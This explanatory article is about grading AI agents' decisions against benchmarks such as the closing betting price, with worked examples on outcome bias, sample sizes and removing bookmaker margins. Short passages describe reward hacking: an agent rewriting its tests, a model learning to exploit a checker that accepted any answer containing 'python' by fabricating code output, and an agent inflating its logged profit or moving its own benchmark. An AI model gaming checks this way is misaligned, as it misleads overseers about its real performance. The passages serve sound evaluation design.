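# Grading AI decisions against a benchmark instead of by their results

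## Why results are a poor guide to the quality of a decision

In benchmark grading, a grader judges a decision made under uncertainty by comparing it with a reference estimate of how good it was, instead of waiting to see how it turned out. This reference, the benchmark, can be a market price, a game solver's value or an expert rubric. Sports bettors, for example, compare the odds they took with the last odds before the event, and call the difference closing line value. The method is relevant to AI because developers often grade and train AI agents by their results, which in many tasks depend a lot on luck.

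Suppose an AI agent bets $100 at a time on tennis matches. On Saturday it backs a player who has a 50% chance of winning, at odds that pay $210 (including the stake) if she wins. Over many such bets the agent would gain an average of $5 per bet, but she loses and the agent is down $100. On Sunday it backs another player with a 50% chance, at odds that pay only $180. Over many such bets the agent would lose an average of $10 per bet, but he wins and the agent is up $80. Someone who looked only at the account would wrongly conclude that Saturday's bet was a bad decision and Sunday's a good one. Because the two matches are independent, this pair of results comes up one time in four.

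### Decisions, outcomes and odds

The decision on Saturday was to stake $100 on that player at that price. The realized outcome is what happened afterwards, including the part due to chance. Between the two stands the expected value: the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Decimal odds make it easy to compute, because they state the total payout per unit staked. For a bet at decimal odds *d* with a win probability *p*, the expected profit per unit is

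*p* × *d* − 1.

A bettor's edge is the expected profit as a share of the stake. On Saturday the agent's edge was 0.50 × 2.10 − 1 = 0.05, or 5%. On Sunday its edge was −10%.

Ex ante quality is how good a decision was in expectation, given the information available at a stated time before the outcome. The time matters because news of an injury an hour after the agent bets makes the price it took look bad, without making the decision any worse. The 50% in this example is an assumption. In practice the grader doesn't know the true chance, so it needs a benchmark.

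Variance measures how widely outcomes scatter. It is the average squared distance from the expected value, and its square root is the standard deviation. Saturday's bet could end at +1.10 or −1.00 per unit staked. Both are 1.05 away from the expected value of 0.05, so the standard deviation is 1.05. That is twenty-one times the expected value, which is the main reason results are a poor guide to the quality of the decision.

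Odds also include the bookmaker's profit margin. One divided by the decimal odds gives the implied probability. Suppose the bookmaker offered 2.10 on Saturday's player and 1.75 on her opponent. The implied probabilities are 47.6% and 57.1%, which add up to 104.8%, and the 4.8% excess is the margin. The simplest way to remove it is to divide each figure by the total, which leaves 45.5% and 54.5%. So the bookmaker had underrated the agent's player by enough to cover the margin. Had the bookmaker rated the match correctly and kept the same margin, both players would have been priced at about 1.91, and either bet would have lost 4.5% on average, even for a bettor who had judged the match correctly.

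### Outcome bias

People tend to judge the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, even when they know the odds. This is called outcome bias. In the classic test, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points. The design probably understated the effect, since every student saw both versions and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Of the eight students asked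 whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Baron and Hershey ran a version with money because raters of a medical case might suspect that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the decision maker knew nothing the raters did not. In one case, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the raters gave his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. The gamble's result also affected their ratings when he chose the sure $200. They gave that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

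The best modern check is a replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 692 participants saw one version of the bypass case, and the risk was 8% in every version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Unlike the original students, most of them thought that outcomes should count, so outcome bias is partly a principle that people will defend. It is also partly a slip, because even the 44 people who said outcomes should not count rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96).

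*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of survey answers, includes a still larger replication, in which 2,058 Americans judged the bypass case. Those who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision 1.66, and those who read that the patient died rated it 0.88. About four weeks later, the same people gave ratings of 1.64 and 1.04. But the two versions also differed in the stated risk of death, which was 8% in the one that ended in success and 2% in the one that ended in death. Respondents rated the safer operation lower, which fits outcome bias well, but the gap of 0.78 is not a clean measure of the bias because the risks differed too.

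Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer as each respondent would, and these simulated people rated the physician favorably whatever happened. AI agents can still show the bias, however. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested agents that write themselves lessons after each task, a common way of letting them improve. Each of 11 models read about a run in which an agent had picked the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model read that lesson alongside the full reliability log and chose a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Six models accounted for most of the effect, which was small or absent in the other five. When three sentences added to the writing instruction told the model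 to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the figure fell to 7.5%.

Some of those switches were defensible, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and about 4 when it included a statement that they were. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference. Someone who draws cards from an unknown deck learns something about the deck, and a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a hint that the decision was poor. A judge shows outcome bias when they already know the odds and still mark the decision down because of the result.

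### How many results it takes

A grader free of outcome bias still has to wait for the luck to cancel. Suppose an agent makes *n* independent bets, each with edge *e* and standard deviation *s*. Its expected total profit grows in proportion to *n*, while the spread of that total grows only with the square root of *n*. The average profit per bet therefore settles around *e*, with a typical error of *s*/√*n*. To tell the edge from zero, the grader wants it to be *z* of those errors wide, so that *e* = *z* × *s*/√*n*. Solving for *n* gives

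*n* = (*z* × *s* / *e*)².

At even money (decimal odds of 2.00), the bettor wins or loses one stake, so *s* is very close to 1. A 5% edge means winning 52.5% of the time. With a strict standard of *z* = 3, the grader needs (3 × 1 / 0.05)² = 60² = 3,600 bets, which takes almost a year at ten bets a day.

Because the edge is squared, small edges take far more bets to confirm. An edge of 10% takes 900 bets, an edge of 2% takes 22,500 and an edge of 1% takes 90,000. Long odds also increase the number because they raise *s*. At odds of 10.00, a 5% edge takes nearly 34,000 bets. A laxer standard of *z* = 2 lowers the even-money requirement for a 5% edge from 3,600 bets to 1,600 but produces more false alarms. Even 3,600 is somewhat low, because it puts the expected result exactly on the threshold, so an agent with a true 5% edge would still fall short about half the time. Giving that agent an 80%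 chance of passing takes roughly 5,900 bets.

A short record of results is almost useless for judging skill. After 100 even-money bets, an agent with a 5% edge is behind more than a quarter of the time. The newsletter essay *Are You Good or Just Up?* uses the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Betting on heads at even money gives a 10% edge, which is large even for a professional. The expected result is 55 heads in 100 flips, but a fair coin lands heads at least that often in 18.4% of trials, so nearly one in five bettors with no skill would have a record at least as good.

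The formula also assumes that the edge stays constant. A developer who replaces the underlying model every few months may never collect 3,600 decisions from the same agent. This is less of a problem in betting, where most bets settle within hours. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) uses the example of a system that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. It may take months or years to learn whether a claim is expensive, and a careless decision that turned out well by luck is then recorded as correct.

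### The same problem in AI evaluations

Scores vary between identical runs even in software engineering, where a program either passes its tests or does not. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests with automatic tests. They ran each setup ten times without changing anything. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes randomness from a model's choice of words, did not eliminate the variation.

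In one pair of runs, the same model wrote 93 identical tokens (the word fragments that models produce) and then diverged over a phrase. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Luck affects a bet like the tennis player's only after the decision, but chance in an agent's sampling also changes the decisions themselves. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical spread, it takes about 9 runs of each agent to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 runs to detect 1 point. As with bets, halving the difference quadruples the number of trials needed. Most papers report a single run, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

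### Noise and exploitable error

Developers use scores to train AI systems as well as to compare them. An outcome reward is a training signal computed from the final result alone, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is easy to compute when a program can check the answer. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this reward does not show which step caused the success or failure.

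Process supervision scores the steps or decisions an AI takes along the way. This gives denser feedback, but the scorer is often a trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias and poor calibration among the weaknesses of such scorers.

Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. A coding agent might rewrite the tests it is supposed to pass.

Once a score drives training, it matters a great deal why the score is wrong. A measured result has three parts:

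measured result = ex ante quality + luck + measurement error.

Unlike luck, which averages zero and is outside the agent's control, measurement error may not cancel out over many decisions. It can have a nonzero average, and the agent may be able to influence it. Suppose the betting agent's profit log counts only settled bets, and the agent can cash out winners early while leaving losers open. Its recorded profit would rise even if its bets were no better. Waiting for 3,600 bets would not correct this, because more bets would only give the developer a more precise estimate of the inflated profit.

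Random mistakes by the grader behave much like luck. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but right answers still earn more, so the errors slow training without misdirecting it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a model that reached 72.0% on a mathematics test although the rewards for 40% of its training questions had been reversed. It reached 75.9% when none were reversed. This tolerance has limits, since another model in the same experiments collapsed at 30%.

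Grading errors do more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on decimal arithmetic and planted faults in the checker that graded the answers. Random faults mostly delayed learning. So did a checker that always rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the model learned to avoid that format. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code and make up its output. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The model rarely triggered this fault at the start of training, so a developer who measured only the checker's initial error rate would have seen little wrong.

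## The closing price in betting markets: what it measures and how well it predicts profit

Bettors can judge almost any bet against the closing price, which is the last odds a bookmaker offers before the match starts. Until then, the bookmaker keeps changing its odds. *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* attributes the changes to news, such as an injury, and to money, such as a large sum staked on one side. The closing price reflects more of both than any earlier price, so in theory it should be the most accurate. Buchdahl is a betting analyst who has written several books on gambling, but he wrote this article for Pinnacle Odds Dropper, a subscription service that alerts bettors to falling odds. The company benefits when readers take closing prices seriously.

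Independent evidence supports the theory. *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* (Miller and Rapach, 2013) compared three successive prices for American football games. One person set the first, bets from eight to ten people shaped the second, and the wider public shaped the closing price. The prices became more informative over the week, although Moskowitz's *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* found that some moves before the close are overreactions.

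In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) compared closing odds from up to 32 bookmakers with the results of 479,440 soccer matches. Home teams with an average implied probability of 50% won about 47% of the time, and the gap stayed close to 3 points from outsiders to strong favorites. Such a steady gap is mostly the bookmakers' margin, and with it subtracted, the odds matched the actual frequency of home wins almost perfectly. In the doctoral thesis *Sports forecasting*, Wunderlich (2022) concludes from the wider literature that statistical models often come close to the accuracy of betting odds but do not surpass it.

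### Removing the margin

Closing line value (CLV) compares the odds a bettor took with the probability implied by the closing price:

CLV = odds taken × fair closing probability − 1.

This is the formula for a bettor's edge, but it uses the market's final estimate because nobody knows the true chance. "Fair" means the grader has removed the margin. In the example of Saturday's bet on the tennis player at 2.10, the bookmaker might offer 1.91 on each player by the start of the match.

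1. Divide one by each of the closing odds. Both players have an implied probability of 52.4%.
2. Add the implied probabilities. They come to 104.7%, so the margin is 4.7%.
3. Divide the player's implied probability by that total. Her fair probability is 50%.
4. Multiply by the odds taken and subtract one. The CLV is 2.10 × 0.50 − 1 = 0.05, or 5%.

Many bettors ignore the margin, divide the odds they took by the closing odds, and subtract one. The result is the raw CLV, here 2.10 / 1.91 − 1, or 9.9%, which is nearly twice the real advantage. Dividing one plus the raw CLV by the total from step 2 gives one plus the CLV.

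Ignoring the bookmaker's margin can change the sign of the closing line value (CLV). In MAFL Online's *Do You Have Closing Line Value?*, a blog post on betting on Australian football, a bettor takes odds of 2.25 and the price closes at 2.10. The raw CLV is 7.1%, but it falls to 2.0% after removing a 5% margin from the closing price. If the price had closed at 2.20, the CLV after removing the margin would have been −2.6%, even though the bettor's odds were better than the closing odds.

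Step 3 assumes that the bookmaker spreads its margin over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Buchdahl calls this method crude, because in many markets the odds on outsiders are worse value than the odds on favorites. Hegarty and Whelan found this pattern, known as favorite–longshot bias, in ordinary odds on European soccer. For the same matches, they did not find it in the Asian handicap market, which gives the weaker team a head start.

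The choice of method matters most for outsiders. If a favorite closes at 1.20 and the outsider at 5.00, consider an agent that took 5.40 on the outsider. Dividing each implied probability by their total gives the outsider a 19.4% chance and the agent a CLV of +4.5%. Another common method raises both implied probabilities to the same power, chosen so that they add up to 100%. The power here is about 1.07, which lowers the outsider's chance to 17.8% and the agent's CLV to −4.0%. The two methods therefore disagree about whether the bet was good. CLV is more dependable near even money, where they give almost the same answer.

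Bookmakers in some sports move the handicap rather than the odds, so the grader has to convert points into probability. MAFL Online does this by assuming that winning margins in women's Australian football follow a bell curve around the handicap, with a standard deviation of 28 points. If a bettor takes odds of 1.87 and the handicap then moves 3 points in the bettor's favor, the bet's chance of winning rises from 50% to 54.3%. The CLV is 1.87 × 0.543 − 1, or about 1.5%.

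### Why CLV contains less luck than profit

Let *d* be the odds taken and *q* the chance of winning given everything known at the close. The bet's expected profit at that moment is *q* × *d* − 1. CLV uses the same formula with the fair closing probability in place of *q*. If the two probabilities are equal, CLV equals the bet's expected profit at the close, and over many bets it has the same average as profit.

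It also varies less, because the result of the match plays no part in it. The law of total variance splits the variance of profit into two parts:

variance of profit = variance of CLV + average variance left at the close.

At the close, the only uncertainty left in a bet's profit is the result of the match. For a one-unit bet at decimal odds *d* with a chance *q* of winning, this gives profit a variance of *d*² × *q* × (1 − *q*). At odds of 2.00 and a 50% chance, the variance is 1. Buchdahl puts the typical standard deviation at about 1.0 for profit on even-money bets and about 0.1 for closing line value (CLV). Their variances are about 1.00 and 0.01, so about 99% of the variance in profit comes from the result of the match, which CLV excludes.

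Some luck remains in the other 1%. If the agent bets on a team and an opposing player is injured an hour later, the price moves in the agent's favor and it gets a high CLV by luck. But such news will hurt an agent that can't foresee it about as often as it helps. The agent's average CLV therefore converges to the edge it had when it placed its bets, as its average profit would, but much sooner.

### How many bets it saves

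The formula for the number of bets needed to tell an edge from zero, *n* = (*z* × *s* / *e*)², also works for CLV. With an edge of 5%, a standard of *z* = 3 and Buchdahl's figure of 0.1 for the standard deviation, the grader needs (3 × 0.1 / 0.05)² = 36 bets, compared with 3,600 for profit. At ten bets a day, that shortens the wait from almost a year to four days.

The ratio is 100 to 1 whatever the edge, because it depends only on the two standard deviations. An edge of 1% takes 900 bets to confirm by CLV and 90,000 by profit. An agent with a true 5% edge needs about 59 bets to have an 80% chance of passing the CLV test. Buchdahl estimates that as few as 50 may be enough. These numbers assume independent bets. Ten bets that rely on the same injury report will move together, so they count for little more than one.

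A strict significance threshold is sensible when people test many strategies at once. In *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022) reviewed 628 strategies for betting with a handicap. At the usual threshold of about *z* = 2, about 31 of them would look significant by chance even if all were worthless. They recommend *z* = 3, and none of the strategies made a significant profit after costs at that level. Strategies tested on fewer bets also tended to look more profitable, as one would expect if the best results came from luck. Likewise, when a developer compares dozens of versions of an agent, some may look better by chance.

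CLV is also better for ranking bettors against each other. Imagine a group whose true edges have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and suppose each of them has placed 200 even-money bets. Luck adds a typical error of 1/√200, or 7.1 points, to a bettor's average profit. It adds only 0.7 points to their average CLV. The correlation between a measure and the true edge is

*r* = 0.03 / √(0.03² + *s*²/200).

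This comes to about 0.39 for profit and 0.97 for CLV. Each bettor would need 20,000 bets before profit ranked them as well as CLV does after 200.

All of this assumes that the closing price is accurate. Suppose instead that errors in the closing price make CLV too high for some bettors and too low for others, depending on the markets they specialize in, and that these errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are unrelated to skill, the correlation for CLV drops from 0.97 to 0.82. More bets would barely raise it, because the errors do not average out.

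### What betting records show

Buchdahl's main evidence is a betting system that estimates the true odds by removing the margin from the odds of one bookmaker, Pinnacle. Most bookmakers restrict customers who win, but Pinnacle accepts them and uses their bets to adjust its odds. The system bets whenever another bookmaker offers better odds than the estimate. Over nearly 20,000 bets, the expected profit was 4.0% of stakes and the actual profit was 3.4%. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points if the bets were near even money and larger at longer odds, so luck could easily explain the difference.

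This record tests the price at the time of the bet, not the closing price. Networked's newsletter post *A view from the Pinnacle* simulated betting with each as the benchmark, using Buchdahl's public data on 22 European soccer leagues. With Pinnacle's earlier odds as the benchmark, 31,247 bets had an expected profit of 3.8% and made 3.6%. With its closing odds, 23,418 bets had an expected profit of 4.3% and made 3.5%, although expected and actual profit have differed much more since 2023. Over the full period, the benchmark roughly predicted the size of the profit as well as its direction.

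Buchdahl also describes a smaller sample from his book *Monte Carlo or Bust*. Pinnacle's odds pointed to 952 good bets at other bookmakers, and in 756 cases the bookmaker that took the bet later shortened its price or left it unchanged. The average shortening was 3.94%. Buchdahl calculates that 65 bets would have been enough to rule out chance. The sample is good evidence that slower bookmakers follow Pinnacle, but it doesn't show whether the bets made money. The 3.94% also includes the bookmaker's margin, so a bettor who beats a closing price by 4% is still slightly behind if that price carries a 5% margin.

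CLV can also miss real skill. Buchdahl gives the example of a bettor who has a new forecasting model and isn't yet known to the leading bookmakers. The market doesn't move toward the bettor's opinion at first, so good bets show no CLV. The bettor may have to stake more money before Pinnacle notices.

Kaunitz and colleagues tested a similar strategy with real money. They estimated fair odds from the average across bookmakers, allowing for the margin, rather than predicting matches themselves. They bet whenever one bookmaker's odds were far enough above that estimate. They first simulated the strategy on past odds, then spent some weeks checking that odds were available and recording bets without placing them. Finally, they staked $50 a bet.

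| Test by Kaunitz and colleagues | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation on odds 1–5 hours before the match | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Bets recorded but not placed | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real money | 265 | 8.5% |

In the two simulations, random bets at the best available odds returned −3.3% and 0.2%, so the strategy clearly did better than chance. The result on closing odds somewhat overstates the strategy's return, because Kaunitz and colleagues used those same matches to choose how far above the fair price the odds had to be. The real-money result is weak evidence by itself. Even after adding the 407 recorded bets, a random strategy would have done at least as well about one time in eleven. The real-money profit of $957.50 is also 7.2% of 265 stakes of $50, not the stated 8.5%.

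The first simulation also suggests that a price benchmark can overstate how often a strategy's chosen bets will win. The average odds implied that 45.9% would win, and 44.4% did. Kaunitz and colleagues describe this as a close match, but the gap is 1.5 points and the standard error over 56,435 bets is only about 0.2 points. At average odds of 2.30, that gap costs roughly 3.5% of stakes, as much as the strategy earned. It probably arose because the strategy looked for cases where one bookmaker disagreed with the rest, and sometimes that bookmaker was right. In the simulation on earlier odds, the chosen bets won more often than the odds implied, 47.6% of the time compared with 46.5%.

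A few months after the real betting began, bookmakers started to limit the accounts. Some checked each bet by hand, and one would accept no more than $1.25, so Kaunitz and colleagues gave up. The results can't have given the bookmakers much proof, since 265 bets are far too few to establish an edge of this size. The bookmakers may well have been looking at the prices at which the accounts bet, although Kaunitz and colleagues do not report how they decided. The limits also mean that a bettor with excellent CLV may never collect the profit it predicts.

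### Profit and forecasting accuracy

*Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2020) argues that betting profits do not prove that a forecasting model is accurate, although researchers often present them as proof. One reason is that profits can come from luck. In the paper's data on women's tennis, more than 5% of strategies that chose bets at random made a profit of at least 10% over 100 bets.

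The other reason would apply even without luck. A bookmaker has to set a price for every outcome, while a bettor can bet only on the prices that look wrong. Suppose two players are evenly matched. The bookmaker gives Anna a 40% chance and offers fair odds of 2.50 on her, while the bettor gives her 60%. Both are wrong by 10 percentage points, but the bettor backs Anna and has an edge of 0.50 × 2.50 − 1, or 25%. If they traded places and kept their estimates, the bettor would offer 2.50 on Anna's opponent, and the bookmaker would take the bet with the same 25% edge. Wunderlich and Memmert call this the profitability paradox.

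They also simulated bettors and bookmakers with errors of various sizes. When the two were equally accurate, the bettor usually made money, and made more when their errors were less correlated. So a bettor's model can be profitable without being more accurate than the bookmaker's, although a more accurate model still made more money when the bookmaker and the correlation were held fixed.

The same applies to CLV. If the market on Anna closes at a fair price of 2.00, the bettor's CLV is 25%, although the forecast was 10 percentage points off. That is the right grade for the decision, because backing Anna at 2.50 was a very good bet, but it doesn't measure how accurate the forecast was. To find out whether an agent's probabilities are accurate, a developer has to score them directly, including those for matches on which the agent did not bet.

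### Whelan's objection

The economist Whelan argues in *The Truth about Closing Line Value* that bettors are given largely wrong advice about beating the closing line, such as the well-known American bettor Spanky's claim that it "guarantees you long term success". Whelan tested the claim on 3,670 NBA games from the 2022/23 to 2024/25 seasons. He collected the odds that licensed American bookmakers offered on each team to win, at six times from a day before the game to ten minutes before. His closing price was the median of the bookmakers' final odds. He sorted all the quotes into ten equal groups by how far they beat the closing price and calculated what a bettor would have made by taking every quote in each group.

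Quotes with positive CLV did better than quotes with negative CLV, but three of the five groups with positive CLV made no profit on average. The ninth group beat the close by an average of 5% but made only 0.2%, while the top group made 11.4%. Among quotes from a full day before the game, the top group made 16% and the bottom group lost 25%. Whelan asks how people who bet early in search of value can be sure they will land in the top group. He thinks most will have equal amounts of good and bad luck and lose about 4.5%, like everyone else.

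The 4.5% is the bookmakers' margin, and it explains most of the result. Whelan measures CLV as the improvement in the odds over the closing odds, without removing the margin, so his figures are raw CLV. A bettor who takes closing odds gets back an average of 95.5 cents per dollar staked. Someone whose odds are 5% better should get back

1.05 × 0.955 = 1.003,

a profit of 0.3%. Whelan found 0.2%. By the same arithmetic, a bettor in this market has to beat the closing odds by about 4.7% just to break even, so groups with a small positive raw CLV ought to lose money. The data refute the slogan that positive CLV guarantees a profit, but they do not refute CLV with the margin removed, which predicted the ninth group's profit almost exactly.

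The match is that close partly by luck. The ninth group has around 20,000 quotes, but they all come from the same 3,670 games, and many are different bookmakers' odds on the same team. The 0.2% could easily be off by a percentage point or more.

Whelan knows that the bookmaker's margin is the issue. He quotes Spanky saying on a 2021 podcast that a bettor must beat the closing price by enough to overcome the margin, and complains that betting advice usually omits this condition. He also blames websites that refer customers to bookmakers and earn a share of their losses, which gives the sites a reason to keep bettors hopeful while they lose.

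The correction doesn't answer one part of his objection. In college basketball, he reports, the easiest way to get CLV is to bet early on big underdogs, but the closing odds on those teams are so poor that even a lot of CLV doesn't produce a profit. If the margin falls mainly on underdogs, dividing by the total will overstate their fair probability and their CLV. A grader in such a market needs one of the methods that remove more of the margin from underdogs.

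Early bettors have a reasonable answer to Whelan's question. A single bet may land in the top group by luck, but someone who bets without skill will not stay there, and a few dozen bets are usually enough to distinguish an average CLV of 5% from zero. Whelan himself accepts that a market that keeps moving in a bettor's direction is a sign of skill.

### The missing test

Whelan grades quoted odds, and the records from Buchdahl and from Kaunitz and colleagues each cover a single strategy, so none of these sources compares bettors. The most direct test would record the odds taken by several hundred bettors, along with the closing odds, and split each bettor's record in half. Researchers could then check whether CLV or profit in the first half better predicts profit in the second.

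Based on the imaginary group of bettors, if the close is accurate, a bettor's CLV over 200 bets should have a correlation of about 0.38 with profit over the next 200, compared with about 0.15 for past profit. Both figures are low because the later profit is mostly luck. Roughly 300 bettors would be enough to detect the difference. A much smaller advantage for CLV would suggest that the closing price has errors that favor some bettors over others.

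No such panel appears to be public. Bookmakers have the necessary records but little reason to release them. The best public data on individual traders come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) followed 1,101 Polymarket accounts selected as possibly skilled. An account that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next. Most of the predictive value disappeared when Jia and Sun left out accounts that had neither gained nor lost money in the earlier week. Knowing last week's result then reduced the average squared error of the forecasts only from 0.2480 to 0.2459. Jia and Sun did not test whether the prices traders got would have predicted better.

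Larger studies of Polymarket also test whether traders' performance persists. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, analyzed 588 million trades and found that monthly performance persists modestly, perhaps only because of how traders enter the sample. A study reported by The Jerusalem Post found stronger persistence, with 44% of the accounts classed as skilled in one sample still skilled in a separate one, compared with about 10% for actively managed mutual funds.

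The closest substitute for the missing test is a 2026 paper by Della Vedova, which Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes. It divides trading skill into picking the right side and getting a good price, and finds that the two are almost unrelated and that price determined who made money. Automated traders, for instance, picked the right side only 49.9% of the time. This supports the idea behind CLV, that a trader's skill is visible in the prices they get. But the paper does not compare past CLV with past profit, and its result depends heavily on the reference price. When Della Vedova used the average price weighted by trading volume, a conventional choice, skill at getting a good price appeared only a fifth as persistent.

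AI developers could run the test themselves. Several hundred different agents would record bets without placing them, and the developers would save the closing odds and check whether CLV in the first half of each agent's record predicts profit in the second half. They would have to confirm that each price was still on offer when the agent chose it. When Kaunitz and colleagues checked by hand, about 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed.

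## Choosing a benchmark and testing it

Closing line value (CLV) is only as reliable as the closing price it uses, and many decisions have no closing price. Before grading an agent, a developer has to decide what the benchmark is, what information it may use and who can influence it. The developer then has to test the benchmark against results. The tests need thousands of outcomes, but the developer can run most of them on old records before the agent makes any decisions.

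### What the benchmark is

Where people bet serious money, a market price is usually the best benchmark, because anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. In games with fixed rules, such as poker, a solver can calculate how good each move was. For most other decisions, the choice is between a panel of experts and a stronger model.

Experts are slow and expensive. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. A model can estimate almost anything within minutes, but it may share the mistakes of the agent it grades. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven leading models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup, and the models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. If an agent and the model that grades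 it both overrate a famous team, a bad bet on that team will get a good grade.

Adding more models does little to fix this. Schröder and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the result, so lower scores are better. Averaging all seven forecasts improved on the typical model by only 0.0047. *ForecastGym* (2026), a live test of forecasting agents, compared four models with market prices. The average of the four scored 0.219 on the last forecasts for each question, and the market scored 0.176.

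### What information the benchmark may use

The closing price is set after the agent's decision and before the outcome, so grading against it can penalize an agent for missing news that did not yet exist. Suppose an agent backs a tennis player at odds of 2.10 when her chance of winning is 50%, which gives the agent a 5% edge. The 50% accounts for a 10% risk that she hurts her shoulder in practice before the match, which would lower her chance to 30%. If practice goes well, her chance rises to 52.2%.

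After an injury, the agent's CLV is 2.10 × 0.30 − 1, or −37%, and the bet looks careless. Otherwise it is about 9.7%, and the bet looks better than it was. The average is

0.1 × (−37%) + 0.9 × 9.7% = 5%,

which is the edge the agent really had. This works even for an agent that mostly backs fragile players, because the risk of injury was already part of their chances when it bet.

The average will be wrong if the grader leaves out some of the bets. A bookmaker may stop taking bets when the injury news breaks, so the data feed has no closing price. If the grader drops those matches, only the 9.7% cases remain, and the agent's edge looks almost twice as large as it was. The errors also don't cancel out when one injury affects many of the agent's bets.

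A developer who is reviewing a single decision can't rely on averages, and should use a price from the moment of the decision, preferably from a different bookmaker. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for example, compares models with prediction markets using the market price from about one minute before the models' information cut-off. However, a price from the moment of the decision doesn't show the benefit of finding news early. If an agent reads about an injury and bets ten minutes before the bookmakers react, only a comparison with the closing price will show its advantage.

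### Who can influence it

Bookmakers such as Pinnacle adjust their odds in response to bets, so an agent that stakes enough can move its own benchmark. Suppose it takes odds of 2.10 on a player whose fair closing probability would have been 48% without the bet, for a CLV of 0.8%. If the stake pushes the closing probability to 50%, the CLV rises to 5%, although the bet is no better. An agent can do this unintentionally, and a later section covers deliberate manipulation. The simplest protections are to keep stakes small relative to the market or to take the closing price from a bookmaker that the agent does not use, though the second is less effective than it seems because bookmakers copy each other's odds.

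### Are the probabilities right?

A benchmark is calibrated if the outcomes it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The developer can check this by grouping similar past prices and comparing each group's average probability with how often the outcomes in that group happened.

Two betting markets on the same matches can give different answers. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, studied the average closing odds on 84,230 matches in 22 European leagues. They sorted bets in the ordinary market, where people bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, into ten groups by estimated chance of winning. Bets in the lowest group, with an average chance of 14%, lost 17% of the money staked, while those in the highest group, with an average chance of 63%, lost 2%.

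This is the favorite–longshot bias, which makes the usual way of removing the margin overstate a longshot's chance. On average, the odds implied a loss of 6.5%, or a payout of 93.5 cents per dollar. The longshots paid out only 83 cents, so their true chance was about

14% × 0.83 / 0.935 = 12.4%.

An agent that backs such teams with a measured CLV of 5% therefore has a real edge of −6.8% (1.05 × 0.83 / 0.935 − 1).

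The Asian handicap market did not have this problem. Bets with about a 26% chance of winning lost 3.5% there, compared with 9.4% in the ordinary market. Bets with about a 48% chance lost 4.1%, compared with 6.1%. This is probably because bookmakers that restrict winning customers dominate the ordinary market, while those that welcome informed bettors do most of their soccer business in handicaps.

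Using the handicap market takes one more step, because some bets end in a refund. With a handicap of one goal, for instance, everyone gets their money back if the stronger team wins by exactly one. That leaves three outcomes but only two prices. Hegarty and Whelan filled the gap with the historical frequency of refunds, which was stable from season to season. The grader can then count a refund as getting the stake back:

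CLV = odds taken × chance of winning + chance of a refund − 1.

At odds of 2.10, with a 38% chance of winning and a 24% chance of a refund, the CLV is 3.8%.

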